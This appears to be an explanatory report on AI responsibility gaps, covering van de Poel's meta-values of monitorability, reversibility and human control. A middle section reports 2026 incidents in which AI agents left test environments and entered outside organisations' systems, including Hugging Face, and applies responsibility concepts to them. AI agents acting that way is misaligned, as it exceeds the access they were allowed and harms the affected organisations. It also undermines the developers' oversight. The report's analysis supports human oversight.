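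The lone inventor is a harder case for Llorca Albareda because there is no group, so the gap cannot be reduced to many hands or to collective agency. Other people's contributions do not explain the gap either, even if the inventor relied on their software and data and so did not really work alone. If the inventor had known everything those people knew, the galloping might still have come as a surprise.

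A better reply is that the inventor's case involves no gap. If letting the dog loose near a child was careless, the inventor is to blame. If it was reasonable, the injury was an accident and no blame is called for. If this is right, the reduction holds, but only because the apparent counterexamples don't call for blame.

It is also doubtful that the two options are alternatives. The 2015 book defines the problem of many hands in a way that requires a responsible collective, so anyone who chooses the first option accepts that groups can be responsible. They need not accept that groups are agents, though, because the book's loosest kind of collective is not organised at all.

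### Are all gaps real, and are all of them bad?

In 2016, Simpson and Müller argued that some such harms are just accidents. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable care, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think we can accept the same for learning machines, provided that the risk to each person is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have established standards for bridges, whereas it is still unclear how far anyone can set comparable standards for AI. Their reply seems right, but it makes the gap look temporary. As standards develop, more harms should turn out to be either somebody's fault or plain accidents.

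Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility takes several forms and that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. For example, if nobody deserves blame for a crash, we can still demand an explanation or insist that someone change the system. This is a good reply to the claim that learning machines leave nobody responsible in any sense, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that sometimes nobody is blameworthy, because people who want to know whom to blame may not be satisfied with an explanation.

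Herman Veluwenkamp thinks the concept of a responsibility gap is flawed. In *What Responsibility Gaps Are and What They Should Be* (2025), he proposes replacing it with two concepts, epistemic gaps and normative gaps. This is close to van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist's distinction between not knowing who did what and having nobody it would be fair to hold responsible. Keeping records of who changed a system, and when, helps with the first problem but may do nothing about the second.

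John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps but welcomes some of them. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about choices in which every option sacrifices something important. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. The doctor can pretend that the choice was easy, leave it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Danaher suggests that leaving it to a machine may have less serious drawbacks than leaving it to another person, but only if we don't then insist on holding someone responsible.

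Somebody still has to decide that the machine should choose, and by what criteria, so part of the burden only moves earlier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to take care. Danaher's argument is most convincing when a careful person could have chosen either way, and it does not excuse avoidable mistakes.

### Taking responsibility for medical AI

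In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby argue that medical systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect create responsibility gaps, and that leaving these gaps open would be a serious moral problem. They propose that clinicians and others with a stake in the system fill the gaps by voluntarily taking on some moral responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault. They think using the systems is permissible if people do this.

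Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, in places with no experienced pathologist, can illustrate this. Its designers made sure that it would rarely miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if people knew the program's limits beforehand. If the program told a healthy patient that they had cancer, a doctor at the clinic could still take responsibility by apologising, explaining what the program can and cannot do, and arranging another test. The manufacturer could pay the patient's costs and look for similar errors.

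Much of this fits van de Poel and Sand's account of taking responsibility. The doctor has a reasonable prospect of gaining some control over how the clinic uses the program, if not over the diagnosis. It is harder to see how anyone can take responsibility for the original error, since nobody can gain control over the past. Perhaps taking responsibility for the error means accepting accountability and liability without becoming blameworthy.

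The proposal also depends on who volunteers. A doctor who has to face the patient will feel more pressure to volunteer than a distant software company, even if the company has more control over the program. As in the Food Warden study, the burden may fall on whoever is closest to the harm.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Another AI company, Anthropic, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, they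 had access without either side knowing.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that it did so after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. The Commission was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that it might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

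Van de Poel's five meanings of responsibility help show what one would need to know before holding anyone responsible. This report applies his distinctions to the incidents and does not present his own judgement of them.

**Obligation.** For the companies, the question is what duties they had before the tests began. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, but it exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. Either way, a company could have a moral obligation to contain its agents. For individuals, the question is whose job containment was, and whether they could monitor the tests and step in. In Anthropic's case, it matters who was supposed to check the internet connection. If each side reasonably left the check to the other, there may have been a gap in obligation before anything went wrong.

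**Accountability** requires the fewest facts. It is enough that the agents belonged to a company that ran or commissioned the tests. Whether the published reports are a sufficient explanation depends on who they are for. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Anthropic said it could not yet release most of its transcripts, to protect the organisations affected. Holding an individual accountable would require knowing what part they played and who they answer to, since an engineer may owe an explanation to their employer but not to Hugging Face.

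**Liability** depends on what losses the affected organisations suffered, whether the law requires fault, and how the contract between Anthropic and its partner divides the costs. For individuals, it also depends on whether the law would ever make an employee pay. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but a fine does not repair anyone's loss, so it is not liability in van de Poel's sense.

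**Virtue** is hard to judge from a single incident. Better evidence would be whether a company regularly looks for problems that nobody has reported, and whether it keeps up expensive precautions after public attention has moved on. Anthropic began its review before any affected organisation had contacted it, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI asked two outside research groups to analyse part of its incident. These are good signs, but a company that mainly wanted to look responsible might do the same. For individuals, it would help to know, for example, who raised concerns that were not part of their job.

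**Blameworthiness** needs the most facts to establish. For a company, one would have to know whether its precautions were reasonable given what it knew, and decide whether a company can deserve blame at all. For individuals, one would have to check the five conditions for each person. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff then decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not realise how significant the agents' earlier activity was. One would need to know what each of these people understood at the time, whether they had the authority to stop the tests, and whether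 anyone had a duty to pass the warnings on.

The same facts would help show what kind of gap there was, if there was one. People can sometimes foresee actions they did not direct, so OpenAI's description of the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed" is not enough to show that the case is like Matthias's robot dog. If the staff together had enough warning to expect the agents to get out, but no one person did, the case would be closer to a problem of many hands. If even someone with all the company's information could not have expected it, the case would be closer to the gap Matthias described.

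## What does van de Poel propose for AI systems that change after release?

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) argues that AI systems which change as they operate will always have some consequences that no designer foresaw. Looking for someone to blame achieves little if nobody could have foreseen what a system would do, so he considers what people can do beforehand. They should make sure they can notice unwelcome changes in a system, find out how they happened, and reverse them.

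Van de Poel saw more reason to worry about AI systems that were not intelligent enough for the tasks people gave them than about machines taking over the world. He called the latter worry intriguing but not very realistic, at least for the foreseeable future. This comparison is now dated because AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote the chapter. Its newest references are from 2021, so he probably wrote it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

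But his argument depends only on a more modest worry, that a system may "disembody" a value, meaning that it originally served the value but has adapted so that it no longer does. Suppose a company designs a program to shortlist job applicants fairly, and lets it keep learning from the recruiters' decisions. A year later it may be favouring applicants from two or three universities, although nobody programmed it to.

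### Artificial agents and technical rules

Van de Poel treats AI as a sociotechnical system, a whole made up of technology, people and rules. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, give the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether the agency treats people fairly depends on the algorithm, but also on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. The programmers control few of these things, so anyone trying to identify who is responsible has to look beyond them.

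A traditional sociotechnical system has three kinds of parts: technologies, human agents, and institutions, by which van de Poel means social rules, not organisations. For AI he adds artificial agents, which carry out tasks and fill roles much as people do, and technical rules, which govern how these agents behave towards one another, people and the rest of the technology. In the hiring example, a technical rule might stop the program from rejecting anybody until a recruiter has confirmed the decision.

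Van de Poel puts artificial agents in their own category because they can have three properties that only the people in such systems used to have. They can be autonomous, meaning they can change how they work without human interference, and interactive, meaning they act on their surroundings and pick up signals from them. Together, these two properties make them adaptive, meaning they can change how they work in response to those signals. Kudina and van de Poel point out that older systems also learn, but only through the people in them. They also describe artificial agents as "non-intentional", so the word "agent" does not imply that the machines can be blamed.

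The three properties fit some AI systems better than others. Van de Poel's definition of AI includes older programs that follow hand-written rules, many of which don't learn after release. The fit is also less clear for a language model whose learned parameters stay fixed between updates, although the system around the model can still change through stored memories, new tools and the habits of its users.

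### Why more care is not enough

Van de Poel distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences:

1. **Lack of due care.** The developers or users could have foreseen the problem but did not. Perhaps nobody tested the shortlisting program on older applicants.
2. **Ignorance.** They could not reasonably have foreseen it. The program may pick up a pattern in the applications that nobody had any reason to suspect.
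3. **Indeterminacy.** The outcome is not settled yet, because it depends on events and choices still to come. What the program favours next year may depend on whom the recruiters hire this year.

Being more careful helps only with the first. AI makes the other two worse, because an adaptive system is shaped by its history as well as its design. The shortlisting program can change without anyone deciding that it should, and how it changes depends on its surroundings, which it also alters. If it shortlists fewer people from some universities, the recruiters will hire fewer of them, and the program will then learn from those decisions.

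Van de Poel admits that it can be hard to tell ignorance from indeterminacy, and that the future of an AI system may be unknown rather than open. He thinks it is at least unknown, since we would not need to build a system that learns if we could predict what it would become. Developers cannot predict the details, but as with Matthias's robot dog, they can often foresee the kind of change that might occur and prepare for it.

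The usual approach to AI ethics is to design systems for human values from the start. In 2019, for example, a European expert group listed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability as such values. Van de Poel supports this approach, but thinks it amounts to taking more care. It reduces unintended consequences but does not remove those that come from ignorance and indeterminacy.

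### Two arguments against moral machines

Another approach, known as machine ethics, is to give AI systems some capacity for moral reasoning so that they keep their own development within bounds. Van de Poel thinks this solution is mistaken, though he considers the motive admirable.

First, van de Poel argued in 2023 that artificial moral intelligence was still very far off, partly because we do not fully understand what human moral abilities consist of. He says that if responsible AI depended on moral machines, we would have good reason for a moratorium on AI.

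Van de Poel also argues that giving machines moral abilities would not be enough, even if it were possible. A machine with moral abilities would still be learning in a world nobody can fully predict, and it would be more complicated. Citing work by Charles Perrow and others on accidents and large organisations, he warns that attempts to control the environment better tend to produce complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Such systems cope badly with unexpected events, so moral machines might have more unintended consequences than other machines.

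This second argument has held up better over time, but it does not rule out machine ethics. Moral reasoning could be worth having even if it prevented only some of the worst consequences. The point about complexity also applies to van de Poel's own proposal, because monitoring tools and emergency controls are extra parts that can fail.

In a Hamburg lecture, *A Fallibilist Approach to AI Value Alignment*, van de Poel (2025) argued against building AI systems that track people's preferences or values in real time. Since we are uncertain what AI should aim at, a system that optimises for its current target may well do more harm than good. The shortlisting program shows how this could happen, since it follows the recruiters' preferences too closely. Van de Poel proposed that we accept that we will never be certain of the right target, and concentrate on preventing serious misalignment instead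 of seeking a perfect match. He would also keep AI under human control, even if that means giving up full alignment.

Anthropic has since tried something close to machine ethics. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed principles. This makes machine ethics harder to dismiss as a distant prospect, though it does not show that Claude has moral intelligence. For now, however, the constitution generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims, because the models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Van de Poel gave human control a similar priority in his lecture, but he wants constraints that a system cannot unlearn, whereas Anthropic relies on training.

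### Meta-values

Van de Poel's alternative is to keep the way AI systems change under "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also recommend. The phrase comes from debates about military drones, where the idea was that people should make any decision to kill, with adequate information and time to reflect. He applies it to what happens to a system after release. Values such as fairness concern what a system does, while meta-values limit how it may change. His conclusion names four:

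- monitorability, so that people can follow how the system is changing;
- reversibility, so that they can return it to an earlier state;
- adaptability, so that they can adjust it;
- accountability, so that they can find out and explain how and why it changed.

The list is provisional. Elsewhere in the chapter he includes transparency in place of monitorability, and he says there may be others.

To make changes reversible, van de Poel suggests that an AI system store versions of itself over time, so that people can go back to an earlier one, much as they can with software updates. He considers it unrealistic to require that all the consequences be reversible. For example, restoring last year's shortlisting program would not give the rejected applicants their jobs. People also need to know both why the program rejected a particular applicant and why it began to reject more applicants like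 her. Without the second explanation, the company would not know which version to restore or how to avoid the same drift next time.

Van de Poel wants designers to build in the meta-values as hard constraints, for example as technical rules, so that the system cannot change them through learning. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm because it would be unwise to fix them permanently. What counts as fair or harmful depends on the context and may change.

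Some of these constraints are easier to guarantee than others. A company can keep old versions and records where the AI system cannot alter them. Guaranteeing that anyone will understand the records is much harder, because neural networks are difficult to inspect, as Matthias described. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Developers may therefore have to hold back from release any system they cannot adequately monitor.

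### Release as an experiment

Even a system that respects all the meta-values will produce surprises. Van de Poel therefore regards the introduction of AI into society as an experiment. The idea predates his work on AI, as 4TU's *Ibo van de Poel* lists a 2011 grant for studying new technologies in this way. On this view, we should ask whether experimenting with a technology in society is acceptable, rather than whether the technology itself is. We have to accept some risk, and we need rules and institutions that let people learn gradually and change course.

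The chapter says little about what those rules would be. For the shortlisting program, the company might start with one department, tell the applicants, and decide in advance what results would make it stop. Competition makes it harder to go this slowly. In 2023, TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* quoted van de Poel as calling the speed of generative AI "a worrying development", because companies trying to stay ahead leave hardly any time to think about values.

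Van de Poel also wants designers to leave room for human intervention, because an experiment is responsible only if people can interrupt it. Engineers often limit intervention to make a product safer. A chainsaw, for example, may run only while the user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it, which makes it hard to saw off one's own hand by accident. He does not object to this in chainsaws, but AI systems will sometimes develop in unexpected ways, and people can correct these systems only if the design allows them to intervene. He also defends intervention on democratic grounds, since users may have different priorities from the designers, and future users may have different values again.

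Kudina and van de Poel describe one way to provide such room, a framework by Alfrink and colleagues for AI systems that people can contest. Its features include letting people ask for human review of a decision.

Because people could use this room to do harm, van de Poel says designers should consider case by case how much to leave. He thinks leaving it may be worthwhile even if it allows some extra misuse. He adds that a completely fail-safe system is unattainable, and that trying to build one may remove the means by which people could correct it.

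This reply leaves open how to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, and it groups together different kinds of intervention. An operator's ability to stop a system and a user's ability to remove its safeguards both allow human intervention, but human control requires only the first. One can therefore accept most of van de Poel's argument and still restrict what users can change.

### What the meta-values could do for responsibility

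Van de Poel does not connect the meta-values to his conditions for forward-looking responsibility, but one can infer a connection. Monitorability and accountability would help with the knowledge and supervision that van de Poel and Sand require, while reversibility and adaptability would provide ways to intervene. If this is right, the meta-values could make it fair to assign a person a responsibility that no one could otherwise bear.

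Suppose the maker of Matthias's robot dog received a report whenever a dog learned a new way of moving, and could restore an earlier version. It would then be reasonable to assign the maker responsibility for ensuring that the dogs were safe around children under normal circumstances. If the maker ignored reports of galloping, it could be to blame for later injuries. The first injury might still be nobody's fault if the report came too late to prevent it.

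Van de Poel and Sand mention a difficulty that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises for human control in general. People hand tasks such as driving to software because it is better at them, so they gain control over traffic safety by giving up control of the car. If Di Nucci is right, letting people override the software at any moment could cause deaths. But the meta-values concern how the system changes, so they do not require a person to approve each driving decision. The director of a bus company is responsible for safety without driving the buses, and the supervisor of an AI system could be responsible in a similar way.

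### Models that anyone can download

These proposals are harder to apply to models that anyone can download. Such models are easily reversible in one sense, because anyone who dislikes a later version can go back to the original files. But the developer cannot restore those files on other people's computers or monitor most of the copies. Users with enough skill can also retrain a model to remove its constraints, so the meta-values are no longer immutable.

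It would therefore be unfair, by van de Poel and Sand's conditions, to make the developer responsible for everything that later versions do. Much of that responsibility would have to go to the people who modify and run them. But the developer controlled the decision to release the model and can be responsible for making that decision carefully. Since it cannot stop the experiment after release, it should have better evidence of safety beforehand than a company that keeps the model on its own servers. However, downloadable models also give users the most freedom to adapt a system to their own values, which van de Poel counts as a benefit.

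### Assigning the work

Someone still has to monitor AI systems after release. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

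The companies accepted these commitments voluntarily, so as companies they are partly taking responsibility. Within each company, though, managers will assign the work to particular people, which is how forward-looking responsibility usually arises. Whether the assignment is fair depends on what those people can do. A safety team that can read a system's records but cannot delay its release has only part of the control it needs. Auditors may have less control, since they can report a problem but normally depend on the company to fix it.

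The team may also rely on the auditors, the auditors on the team, and the managers on both, which would recreate the problem of many hands. The standards could reduce this risk by requiring each company to name the person who must act on a warning and to give that person the authority to stop or restore the system.
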